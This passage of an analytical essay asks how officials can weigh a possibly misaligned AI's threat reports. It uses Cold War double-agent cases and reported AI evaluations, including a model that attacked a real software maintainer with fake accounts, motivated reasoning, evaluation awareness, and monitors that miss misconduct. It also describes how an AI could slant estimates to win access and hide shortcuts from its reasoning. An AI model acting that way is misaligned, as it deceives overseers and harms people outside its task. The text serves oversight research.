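Asking more questions of the same kind would not solve this, because the officials need questions on which a dishonest AI would gain by lying. But most of those concern the rival's present intentions, and if the officials already knew the answers, they wouldn't need the AI's estimate.

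### Why a misaligned AI might exaggerate the rival

So far the dishonest AI has been one that leans towards alarm. The case for expecting that lean has six premises.

1. The AI has an objective that reaches beyond the report it is writing.
2. More access, less scrutiny or faster deployment would serve that objective.
3. A cabinet that fears the rival more will grant these things.
4. The AI's reports respond to this connection, either because the AI can work it out or because training rewarded reports that exploited it.
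5. The AI can overstate the danger with little risk of exposure.
6. Nothing else, including honest reporting, would serve the objective better.

The third premise has the best support. The Pentagon's AI strategy, which called slowness a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", also ordered faster deployment and fewer procedural obstacles. A government that feels less threatened has less reason to accept imperfect alignment in exchange for speed. The fifth premise also looks plausible in the running example, where the AI could select 200 of the more alarming pictures from 40,000, or write "begin" where "be ready" was equally defensible.

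The first premise is much less certain. The trained agent that ran to the right-hand end of every obstacle course had the wrong objective, but that objective didn't extend beyond the course. If an AI's objective reaches further, the second premise becomes more plausible, because access and freedom from interference help with many long-range aims. The fourth premise doesn't require the AI to be secretly planning anything, since training that scored alarming drafts higher could have produced the bias toward alarm.

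An official who thought each premise was 80% likely, assuming the ones before it were true, would give the conclusion about a 25% chance. That would be too low to justify treating every alarm from a misaligned AI as a lie, but high enough that the official shouldn't ignore the possibility.

One objection is that a misaligned AI may have no goal that the rival's danger affects. Martin and Mercer warn against reading too much intention into a model's output. In one experiment, a model traded on an inside tip and hid the reason from its manager. They suggest that management's disapproval had no bearing on the model's stated goal of making money. In their view, language models are "bullshitters rather than outright liars" because they neither know nor care whether what they write is true. They were judging the models of early 2025, and even if their view still held, it would not reassure the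 cabinet much, because an AI that raises false alarms out of habit does as much damage as one that raises them on purpose. However, an AI without a goal would have no reason to save its lie for a crisis.

A misaligned AI might also prefer to understate the threat. Frightened people are more willing to grant exceptions, but they are also more likely to check what they are told. Officers caught the false report about the Chinese ship because they looked again before the operation. A war might also destroy the data centres an AI runs on, or lead commanders to disconnect any system they don't understand. An AI with something to hide may be better off if people stay calm and don't read the logs.

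The third possibility is that the AI writes what its users expect to read, which researchers call sycophancy. It would give alarming estimates to an anxious cabinet and soothing ones to a complacent cabinet, and each would take them as confirmation. Officials can test for this by submitting the same intercepts twice, once with a covering note from a worried general and once with one from a sceptical diplomat. If the estimate changes to match the note, the AI is echoing its readers. If the estimate is too high both times, the AI is overstating the threat regardless of what its readers expect, which could be deliberate or the result of an innocent bias.

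These objections make it unsafe to assume a lean towards alarm.

### Reports against interest

Lawyers and historians give extra weight to a report against interest, which is a statement that a deceptive source would have had reason not to make. Whether an AI's report qualifies depends on what the cabinet suspects.

| Suspected fault | Expected lean | Report that deserves extra weight |
|---|---|---|
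| It gains from wider access and less scrutiny | Overstates the danger | The rival is harmless |
| It gains from calm | Understates the danger | The rival is about to attack |
| It writes what users expect | Follows the cabinet | Whatever contradicts the cabinet |
| It makes its own work look complete | Neither, but hides gaps | An admission that it missed something |

If the cabinet suspects all four faults, no report about the rival is clearly against interest. The idea is most useful when officials have evidence of one fault, for example from knowing how the developers rewarded the AI.

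Morris models how this kind of reasoning can affect an honest adviser. An adviser receives imperfect information about which of two equally likely states is true. The adviser is either good, sharing the decision-maker's preferences, or biased towards one answer. If the bias is towards "danger", an alarm in the last round deserves less weight than a reassuring report, as in the earlier alarm example.

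In the earlier round, where reputation still matters, warning of a danger lowers the adviser's reputation even if the danger turns out to be real. A good adviser who wants to keep her influence may therefore withhold a true warning. Morris mentions a Cold War foreign-policy analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but feared looking soft on communism. If advisers care enough about later influence, their reports in the earlier round carry no information.

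Something similar could happen to an honest AI even if it doesn't care about its reputation. If officials distrust alarms and mark down alarming drafts, further training could teach the AI to leave warnings out. Morris also finds effects in the other direction. Biased advisers tone down their advice to protect their reputations, and early reports help the decision-maker tell biased advisers from honest ones. Which effect is strongest depends on the case.

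An enemy can also deliberately send reports that harm its own interests. Sobel's patient adviser does this each time he tells a truth he would rather hide, because the trust he gains is worth more to him than what he loses. Soviet intelligence ran such an operation against the CIA for years.

### The agents who reported for Moscow

Aldrich Ames was a CIA officer who began spying for the Soviet KGB in the spring of 1985. At the time, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), he headed the counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations, a post he had held since 1983, and regularly reviewed whether the CIA's Soviet agents were genuine.

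Orleans (2025) recounts in *Beautiful in Another Context* that Ames started by selling the names of agents the CIA already knew were KGB plants. He told himself this would hurt nobody, but it showed the KGB which of its plants had failed, and so how to prepare better ones. On 13 June 1985 he sold the names of more than a dozen real agents. The KGB arrested them over the next two years and executed many.

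The CIA had lost its best sources on the Soviet government, and the KGB could now replace them with sources it controlled. A controlled source is an agent who appears to work for one side while the other side directs what he reports. Time's *The CIA* reports that six or more double agents passed on a mixture of real and false information. The real information, which intelligence officers call "feed", made the false information believable.

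This is close to what Sobel's theory predicts, except that the KGB could mix small falsehoods into true reports for years instead of waiting to tell one big lie. The CIA still had some agents whom neither Ames nor Moscow had exposed, but it had lost many of the people whose reports could have contradicted the false ones.

Some CIA officers suspected or knew that Moscow controlled these sources. The agency's rules allowed them to pass on reports from such sources if they included a clear warning. John Deutch, then the CIA's director, disclosed in *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment* (1995) that readers had not received this warning for some of the most sensitive reports. Some agency officials disputed the finding and said they had properly identified the doubtful sources.

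Senator Arlen Specter, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, said that mid-level officers had made the decision because they thought they had screened out the disinformation. According to Time, one officer sent out 16 reports without a warning, reasoning that the feed was still accurate and valuable. Powers, in *The CIA*, suspects the agency of a worse motive, keeping the reports flowing to hide the loss of its real agents. Both explanations could be true, since it is easier to believe in a source that would be embarrassing to lose.

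Screening fails because officers can only remove the false reports they can check. If a source supplies 100 reports and officers can check 60, a competent opponent makes those 60 true and puts ten false reports among the other 40. The officers find no errors and conclude that the source is reliable, although a quarter of the reports they couldn't check are false. An official who verifies the AI's translations and then trusts its reading of the rival's intentions uses the same method.

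### How many reports, and how many reached a president

Deutch and Specter both gave the number of unlabelled reports as 95, but their other figures differ. Specter published his figures on 9 November 1995, and Deutch published his a month later. Risen reported Deutch's account in *Spy's Treason Had Far-Reaching Effects On U.S. Foreign Policies*.

| | Specter | Deutch |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled reports | 95 | 95 |
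| From sources the CIA believed were double agents | 35 | 35 |
| From sources under suspicion | The remaining 60 | 60 |
| Reached a president | 11 of the 35 | At least 3 of the 95 |

Two of Deutch's three reports came from suspected sources and one from an agent the CIA believed Moscow controlled. Counting only reports from agents believed to be controlled, Specter's figure is 11 and Deutch's is at least one. The two figures are compatible because of the words "at least", which Risen's article leaves out. They may also measure different things, since Specter counted reports that went to presidents and Deutch counted reports that featured in papers written for a president. There could easily be more of the first kind.

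Deutch's damage assessment team identified about 900 reports from 1985 to 1994, and the 95 are the ones that came from known or suspected double agents and lacked a warning. Neither total is a count of false reports. Some of the 95 may have been entirely true, and some of the reports with warnings may have been false.

### What difference the reports made

According to Government Executive's *Rethinking Intelligence* (1996), the CIA's damage assessment found that tainted reports had led the agency and the Pentagon to overestimate Russian military capability. Deutch told Congress that the reports had played a "substantial role" in the debate. Specter went further, saying that an inflated view of Soviet strength might have cost billions of dollars in unnecessary weapons. Members of Congress pointed to the F-22 fighter.

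Intelligence officials replied that the Pentagon would never buy a weapon based solely on what a Russian spy had said. The Christian Science Monitor points out that the F-22 dates from the early 1980s, before Ames began spying. Donald Yockey, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer in the late 1980s, said he had relied more on military intelligence than on the CIA and had been under pressure to spend less. A Pentagon panel led by the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency found no case in which a tainted report had "in and of itself" shaped a policy or purchase.

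The Pentagon could easily pass the test set by that last phrase. Large purchases rarely depend on one set of reports, so the reports could have slightly influenced many decisions without contradicting the finding. Deutch himself said the effect on weapons programmes ranged from negligible to "measurable, but only on the margin". His team singled out a study of American forces in the late 1980s, some plans for logistics and bases, and reports that may have exaggerated Soviet work on cruise missiles and fighters. Specter quoted a defence official who put the cost of speeding up some purchases at about $200 million, a serious sum but far below "billions". The evidence that the reports affected how officials saw Soviet strength is stronger than the evidence that they had a large effect on what officials bought.

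Even the effect on their views is hard to measure, because the false reports arrived just as the true ones stopped. Deutch said the loss of real agents had made it harder to see how far Russian military technology had declined. Some of the overestimate may therefore have come from missing information rather than lies. The cabinet could face the same problem if its AI slanted the estimate and also left out the reassuring pictures.

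The readers' interests mattered too. Time reports that in 1993 the Pentagon received a report on Russian anti-aircraft weapons with a clear CIA warning about its source. Air Force officials thought the report would help their $73 billion F-22 programme, and they cut the warning from the summary they sent to Deutch, then a senior Pentagon official. The KGB's aims hardly mattered by then. A ministry that needed a frightening AI estimate to support its budget could leave out warnings about the AI in the same way.

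It isn't clear that exaggeration served Moscow. Deutch concluded that the Soviets had wanted to look like a superpower with strong military research. Powers objects that American rearmament was helping to bankrupt the Soviet Union, so by the late 1980s frightening Washington would have hurt Moscow. He suggests that the KGB may have been working against the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to slow the arms race. Well-informed people still disagreed about the motives of a familiar opponent after its deception had come to light, so officials should not be confident that they can predict whether a misaligned AI would exaggerate a threat or play it down.

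### Zhomov, who told the CIA which agents were plants

In May 1987, on the night train from Moscow to Leningrad, a stranger passed documents to Jack Downing, the CIA's chief in Moscow. The stranger was Aleksandr Zhomov, a KGB officer who supervised the teams that followed CIA officers around the city. He wrote that he was unhappy with his country and his marriage, and offered to spy in return for a new life in America. Orleans reconstructed the case from public sources, which sometimes contradict each other.

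He seemed the ideal source. The CIA was desperate to know why it had lost its agents, and a man in his position could plausibly explain. He was also a KGB staff officer, and the agency's Soviet division had a rule of thumb that the KGB never used its own staff officers as plants, because they knew too much and might really defect. The rule went back to a 1971 study of past cases. Orleans thinks Ames probably told the KGB about it.

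In June, Zhomov warned that the KGB was about to send a series of false volunteers to waste the CIA's time. Volunteers matching his descriptions began arriving in July. His forecast was specific and harmed his own service, and the CIA saw for itself that it came true. But the KGB had both made the forecast and sent the volunteers, so the forecast's accuracy proved only that Zhomov knew the plan.

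The CIA then strengthened Zhomov's position. It feared that turning the false volunteers away would expose him, so it pretended to believe them. They soon took up most of the Moscow station's time. Two of them gave themselves away through clumsy work, and the station apparently blamed the KGB's usual carelessness, an explanation that fitted badly with Zhomov's main message.

His main message was that brilliant KGB surveillance and poor CIA methods had caused the losses. This was false, but he supported it with a complete and accurate list of the arrested agents and what had happened to each of them. If the CIA believed his explanation, nobody would look for a traitor at headquarters. An AI could mislead a cabinet in the same way, by selecting genuine pictures of troops and adding a false account of why they were there.

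The KGB made him credible by releasing true secrets, which it generally hated doing. Soviet officers feared they might later be accused of treason for approving a document. A misaligned AI might not have the same reasons to hold back. It loses nothing by correctly translating a message about bridging equipment, unless its objective happens to favour the rival. It could therefore build a much longer record of truthful reports than the KGB could.

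The two CIA officials who decided to run Zhomov had doubts about him from the start, but reasoned that even a plant would show them which subjects the KGB wanted to mislead them about. They also had reason to avoid excessive suspicion. In the 1960s the agency had treated almost every Soviet volunteer as a probable plant, including Yuri Nosenko, and the 1971 study found that most of those the agency had condemned were probably genuine.

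However, Zhomov controlled how the CIA could question him. About once a month, on a Friday night he chose, he took papers from Downing's unlocked car and left new ones there. When CIA officers wanted to ask him harder questions, some of their superiors worried that this would "make him mad". He answered some of the questions vaguely and said he was saving his best information until he was safely in America, but he never asked when that would be. His reports also apparently helped persuade the CIA to reject at least one genuine Russian volunteer, Sergey Fedorenko.

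The first solid contradiction of Zhomov's story came from another source in November 1989, when Sergey Papushin, a former KGB officer, defected and recognised Zhomov's photograph. Papushin described him as happily married and devoted to his daughter. By April 1990, after three years of reports, the five people at headquarters who knew of the case were still about as unsure of Zhomov as when they began. They voted after every exchange on whether he was genuine, and a majority thought so only about half the time.

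*Le Bureau des Légendes* (Galiani and Mettola La Giglia, 2026) presents an economic model of agents whom two rival intelligence services force to work for both, and concludes that the arrangement must eventually collapse. One reason is that a service keeps learning about the agent from how hard he works for it and from secrets it can trace back to him. A patient AI that did the same work as an honest one would give officials much less to learn from.

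The CIA finally settled whether Zhomov was genuine by offering him an escape, which a real defector would want but a KGB officer could not accept. It gave him an altered American passport and told him to travel through Estonia to Helsinki in July 1990. He did not arrive. On the Leningrad train, a man who may have been Zhomov slipped the wife of Downing's successor an angry note complaining that the passport was too dangerous to use. When the couple got off the train, they saw Zhomov among the KGB officers following them.

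## What an AI's account of itself is worth

The CIA could question Zhomov only on nights he chose, but a cabinet has much better access to its AI. Officials can question it at any hour, repeat the same test a hundred times, read the notes it writes while it works, and have other AI systems review the results. They can also return it to an earlier point in a task to see whether it does the same thing again.

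Much of what they learn this way still passes through the AI, though some kinds of evidence depend on it more than others.

| Evidence | What the suspect AI supplies | What people can establish without trusting it |
|---|---|---|
| Its answers to questions about itself | The whole answer | Whether it later acts as it said it would |
| Its behaviour in tests | The behaviour, which it may adjust if it recognises a test | What it did in the test, if people score the result |
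| Its written reasoning | The text | Which actions followed the text |
| Other models' verdicts on it | The material under review, and more if the reviewer is a copy or close relative | Whether a sample of the verdicts survives a check by hand |

### What it says when someone asks

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to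 press its maintainer to accept the code. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had treated the maintainer as a character in the exercise. Yet iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes working notes in which the model also wrote that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was probably "genuinely real".

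Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated whether the model had lacked the facts. A model on a long task runs out of room for its history, so the software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model resume its task for up to 50 turns. A simulator invented the replies so that nothing could reach the real internet. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would do harm and whether it fell within the exercise.

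After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample.

An explicit order did more than all those facts to stop the model from attacking. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. That is still worrying for so plain an instruction, although in normal use such an order would usually come from the user or the operator, not from a summary.

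Other models shared Mythos 5's gap between answers and conduct. Six of the seven models in these replays often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5. The size of the gap depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models, all from Anthropic.

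Reid's man would call himself honest whether he was or not, so his answer was worthless. Mythos 5's case is odder, because many of its answers were correct but it didn't act on them. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they didn't have enough information about the training to check this. If they are right, an interview mainly measures how the AI behaves in interviews. An official who asks the AI whether it would be wrong to drop pictures that weaken the threat estimate will probably get the right answer, but that answer will be weak evidence of what the AI does with the 30,000th picture.

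Once the summary contained enough facts, the model judged the attack better when asked directly than it had through its own conduct, so officials could reasonably ask an AI about a plan before letting it act. But with few or no additions to the summary, Mythos 5 usually failed to call the attack harmful and out of scope. Its answers also depended on when it was asked, because it described the maintainer as simulated more often the further it had got with the task.

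The reasons Mythos 5 gave were poor. For example, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and often inferred that the maintainer was an AI. A human who used such an assistant would have the same file, so finding it should not change the odds at all. The researchers listed 15 kinds of justification that they judged clearly invalid and counted how often each model used them. Mythos 5 used them most often. Every invalid justification supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

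Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". Weaker Anthropic models made fewer such errors, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers think the most likely motive was finishing the assigned task, but they describe their evidence for this as indirect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blames motivated reasoning, along with a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It says that earlier system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes on its models' tests, had described both.

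This fault biases the AI's advice in a particular direction, but the AI isn't trying to manipulate the cabinet. An AI told to produce a firm estimate by Friday might talk itself into thinking that an intercept that complicated the estimate was a decoy. If officials then asked whether it had considered the intercept fairly, it could repeat the same bad reasons coherently.

### Clean records from an AI that suspects a test

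Watching what the AI does avoids the gap between what it says and what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target, and recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also examined the reasons each model wrote when it stopped before doing so. Opus and Mythos are Anthropic's models, and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

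| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it wrote down for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
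| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have perfect scores, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected difficulties, so it might do worse if an attack were easier. These reasons come from the models' own writing and could not be inferred from the scores alone.

The table also shows how much one set of tests can miss. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic found that it behaved roughly like Opus 4.8. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code more than seven times as often, but Opus 4.8 frequently ran out of room before the end, so its true rate may be higher.

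When a model suspects that something about a test is artificial, the effect on its score depends on what it suspects. If it thinks the people and computers are fake, it may do things to them that it would not do to real ones, and the test will make it look worse than it is. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tools were returning fabricated results, so its 32% is hard to interpret. If a model thinks that someone is checking its conduct, which is called evaluation awareness, it may behave better than usual, and the test will overstate how well it behaves.

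Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count misconduct as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated. Mythos 5 had called a real person simulated in the original incident, so a model's belief that nothing is real is not very reassuring.

Evaluation awareness is the more serious problem for a faction that wants reassurance. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

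Suppose officials ran 100 such tests and saw no misconduct. A model that misbehaved 3% of the time would pass all 100 only about one time in 20, so the officials could be fairly confident that the rate was below 3%. But if they counted only the four runs in which the model did not raise the possibility of a test, the same reasoning would rule out only rates above 53%. The limit they can justify should lie between these two figures, since a model can consider that it may be in a test and still behave as it otherwise would, as Anthropic asks its Claude models to do.

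A model's silence about being tested does not show that it was unaware of the test, either. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) looks separately at whether models tend to distinguish tests from real use and whether they can. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test unprompted in only 2% of AISI's runs, but identified the purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards.

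Figures from different tests are hard to compare. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts. Anthropic used a stricter measure for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how far awareness of a test had shaped the model's behavior. A score of 6 or more meant that this awareness was linked to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

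cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that this still leaves out what a reader most needs, namely whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, and by how much. The objection is fair. A reader who knows only that awareness influenced 43% of transcripts cannot tell how to correct the test results.

Directly changing a model's suspicion that it is being tested is a better experiment than comparing runs with and without suspicion. That comparison would be inconclusive because the more artificial scenarios may also be the most tempting. In 2025, Anthropic researchers identified patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that accompanied recognising a test, suppressed them, and ran the model through test scenarios again. Some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common. The researchers concluded that awareness of tests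 accounted for part of the model's good conduct but not all of it.

People also behave better when they think someone is watching, and Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic did not regard Sonnet 4.5's behaviour as malicious. That may be right, but a cabinet needs to know how the AI behaves in ordinary use, whatever the reason it behaves differently in tests. The experiment also requires access to the model's internal workings, which a vendor may not give its customers. Suppressing one pattern shows only the effect of that pattern, so a model might still recognise tests in some other way.

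Scores in AISI's table improve with Anthropic's later models, which may reflect better training. Opus 5.5 also never attacked in the replays of the original incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of tests explains the change. In its own study, AISI says only that it cannot confidently credit better alignment, because the newer models were also much more likely to recognise the test. An official who considered Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5 equally trustworthy should now prefer Opus 5.5, since a model that behaves well at least when it suspects a test is better than one that often doesn't. How much better it would be in real use is uncertain.

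### Reading what the AI writes while it works

Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text a model produces while working toward an answer or an action. The AI writes all of it, just as it writes its answers in an interview. But the model usually relies partly on this text to reach its answer or action, so a model that needs to plan an attack in writing can't easily leave the attack out. Officials can also compare what the model wrote with what it then did.

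Checking AI systems' reasoning and logs has exposed real misconduct. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, says that current models still seem fairly bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left a great deal of evidence in reasoning, logs and other records. In an OpenAI case he links to, a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. AISI also relied on written reasoning in the Mythos 5 incident, which Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood at all without it.

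A confession in the AI's notes deserves a lot of weight. If the AI writes that it is leaving out a picture because it would weaken the estimate, officials should look for that picture. Notes without a confession are weaker evidence of good conduct, because an AI can misbehave in several ways without confessing it there.

The simplest possibility is that the model never considers the harm. In AISI's replays, models explicitly reasoned about harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. In the rest, a reader searching for guilty thoughts would have found none, but might still have found the plan itself.

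A model can also write a justification that persuades the reader. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's system for reviewing transcripts afterwards would probably not have flagged Anthropic's own incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable. As far as anyone knows, that reasoning was sincere and not written to deceive a reviewer, but it was self-serving and misleading.

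Training can make the problem worse. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by taking just as many without mentioning them. Mentions of shortcuts would fall in both cases, so counting them wouldn't show whether the model was taking fewer.

A model that learned to keep quiet would make clean notes much less informative. To take invented figures, say officials think there is a 20% chance that the AI took a shortcut on a given task, and then find no mention of one. If 10% of shortcuts go unmentioned, the chance falls to

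(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

If 35% go unmentioned, it falls only to about 8%. The notes look equally clean in both cases, so officials need to know how the developer trained the model before they can judge how much to rely on them.

*Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026, has a section on how the company exposed written reasoning to grading pressure "Quite a Lot". A faction could apply the same pressure without meaning to. If officials marked the AI down because they disliked its notes, later training on those marks could teach it to write more agreeable ones.

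Written reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. UK AISI found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what the reasoning shows when testers ask them to. The technical report behind those findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people catch an AI's misconduct are weakening, some faster than expected. Written reasoning is still a good source of evidence for officials, but it is getting worse, and AISI does not think other methods can fully replace it yet.

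Rein recommends treating an AI's transcripts and reasoning as untrusted input, and protecting the systems that record and display them as carefully as any other critical security system. Using a log of the AI's actions kept by separate software requires less trust in the AI than using its reasoning, provided that the AI cannot alter the log. In the running case, the officials have such logs but read the AI's summary of them instead, which turns evidence that required little trust in the AI into a form of self-verification.

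### Models that test and grade their relatives

Nobody can read millions of pages of logs, so developers and testers give much of the reviewing to other models. Using an unrelated model would largely remove the suspect AI from the process, but the reviewer is often an earlier version of the suspect AI, or the same model with different instructions.

AISI used an automated process to write its 100 scenarios, and Anthropic's Opus 5 ran them by simulating the surrounding world. Opus 5 therefore ran its own tests, on which it scored 1%. There is no sign that it favoured its own family of models, since its relative Mythos 5 came out worst. Still, readers of the table have to trust that Opus 5 made each scenario equally tempting and believable for every model.

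Anthropic relies more on its models to judge one another. Its safety case for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, described tests of whether the model, acting as a monitor, would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. The company observed nothing concerning, but Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the grading. If both models tend to excuse the same things, Opus 4.5 could have passed conduct that a person would have failed.

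The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Such a review can be useful if readers treat Claude's objections differently from its approval. They can check an objection, such as a gap in an argument, without trusting Claude, but they would have to take its approval on trust, and Claude is one of the systems whose danger the report assesses.

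The largest example of a model reviewing its own family came after four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first had an AI agent scan roughly 141,000 transcripts for hacking tests in which Claude could have had internet access. The agent found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic found in August while assembling files for METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI. That set contained the fourth incident, from January 2026.

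Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The process found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Claude's review found the four known incidents again, which is a real check because Anthropic knew about them beforehand. But with only four to find, a search that caught half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The known incidents may also be easier to spot than any that remain, since people or earlier searches had already found them. No team of people could have read 9.2 million transcripts, though, so the realistic alternatives to Claude's review were a much smaller sample or a different company's model.

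Even an AI grader that doesn't favour related models can miss their mistakes, because different models often make the same errors and a grader is poorly placed to catch an error it would have made itself. There is also evidence of favouritism. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models judge summaries of news articles, including their own. Without special training, GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and two other models 73.5% of the time, and it tended to score its own higher. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own text better, the models' preference for it increased along with that ability.

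Those models are old, and preferring one's own summary is very different from covering up an attack. The finding still matters to the cabinet, because its AI summarises its own safety tests and may favour its own account of three minor failures. Self-recognition could also cause problems in the tests themselves, because a model that can recognise its own prose might recognise a scenario that its copy wrote and suspect a test.

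### What METR's reviews added

Outside reviewers can examine the same evidence without the developer's reasons for accepting it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the safety case for Opus 4.6 in March. The reviewers saw the full text, including five passages Anthropic had redacted from the public version, and sent the company more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible".

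METR was less satisfied with the argument. It expected that models could recognise the artificial scenarios in Anthropic's tests, and said that relying on those scenarios without a deep analysis of evaluation awareness weakened the evidence against misaligned goals. It also noted some low-severity misconduct that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. METR recorded its view as "uncertain" on Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

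In their correspondence, some of Anthropic's answers persuaded METR to drop or soften its objections. Anthropic also disclosed that one set of experiments, on whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, had flaws and had probably overstated the model's skill. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered flaws in the other experiments.

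An outside reviewer adds less when it sees only what the developer has written. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They could find flaws in the reasoning, but a false figure in the report would have misled them. By then, Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

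METR had far more access when it reviewed another part of the same report, on AI that automates AI research, and it drew on extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

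Outside reviewers can also test for the wrong thing. Before the release of Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to estimate what it could do. Those tests did not measure whether it would stay within its instructions, and the following month it attacked a software maintainer in AISI's exercise.

METR said it would have been less confident in its March verdict on Opus 4.6 if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. The January incident that Anthropic's first search missed involved an early version of the model. It happened during a test, so METR was right about the public record. But nobody found the transcript in the two months before METR's review or the five months after it, so during that time nobody connected the model with such an incident.

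## How a shared source distorts the comparison of threats

Suppose the cabinet has used the AI's reports to estimate the danger from the rival and the danger from the AI. To decide how far to rely on the AI, it needs to know which danger is larger. Two estimates that each look reasonable can still rank the dangers wrongly, because the comparison depends on how the errors in both estimates combine.

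### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Put both dangers on one scale from 0 to 100, for example the damage the state should expect over the coming year. Let *R* be the estimate for the rival and *A* the estimate for the AI. The variance of the difference between them is

Var(*R* − *A*) = Var(*R*) + Var(*A*) − 2Cov(*R*, *A*).

The last term contains the covariance, which is positive if the two errors tend to be in the same direction and negative if they tend to be in opposite directions. Suppose the AI's true danger is 50 points and the rival's is 40, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of wrongly ranking the rival as the more dangerous is as follows.

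| Correlation between the errors | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance that the rival wrongly looks more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | 6 | 6% |
| 0 | 14 | 24% |
| −0.8 | 19 | 30% |

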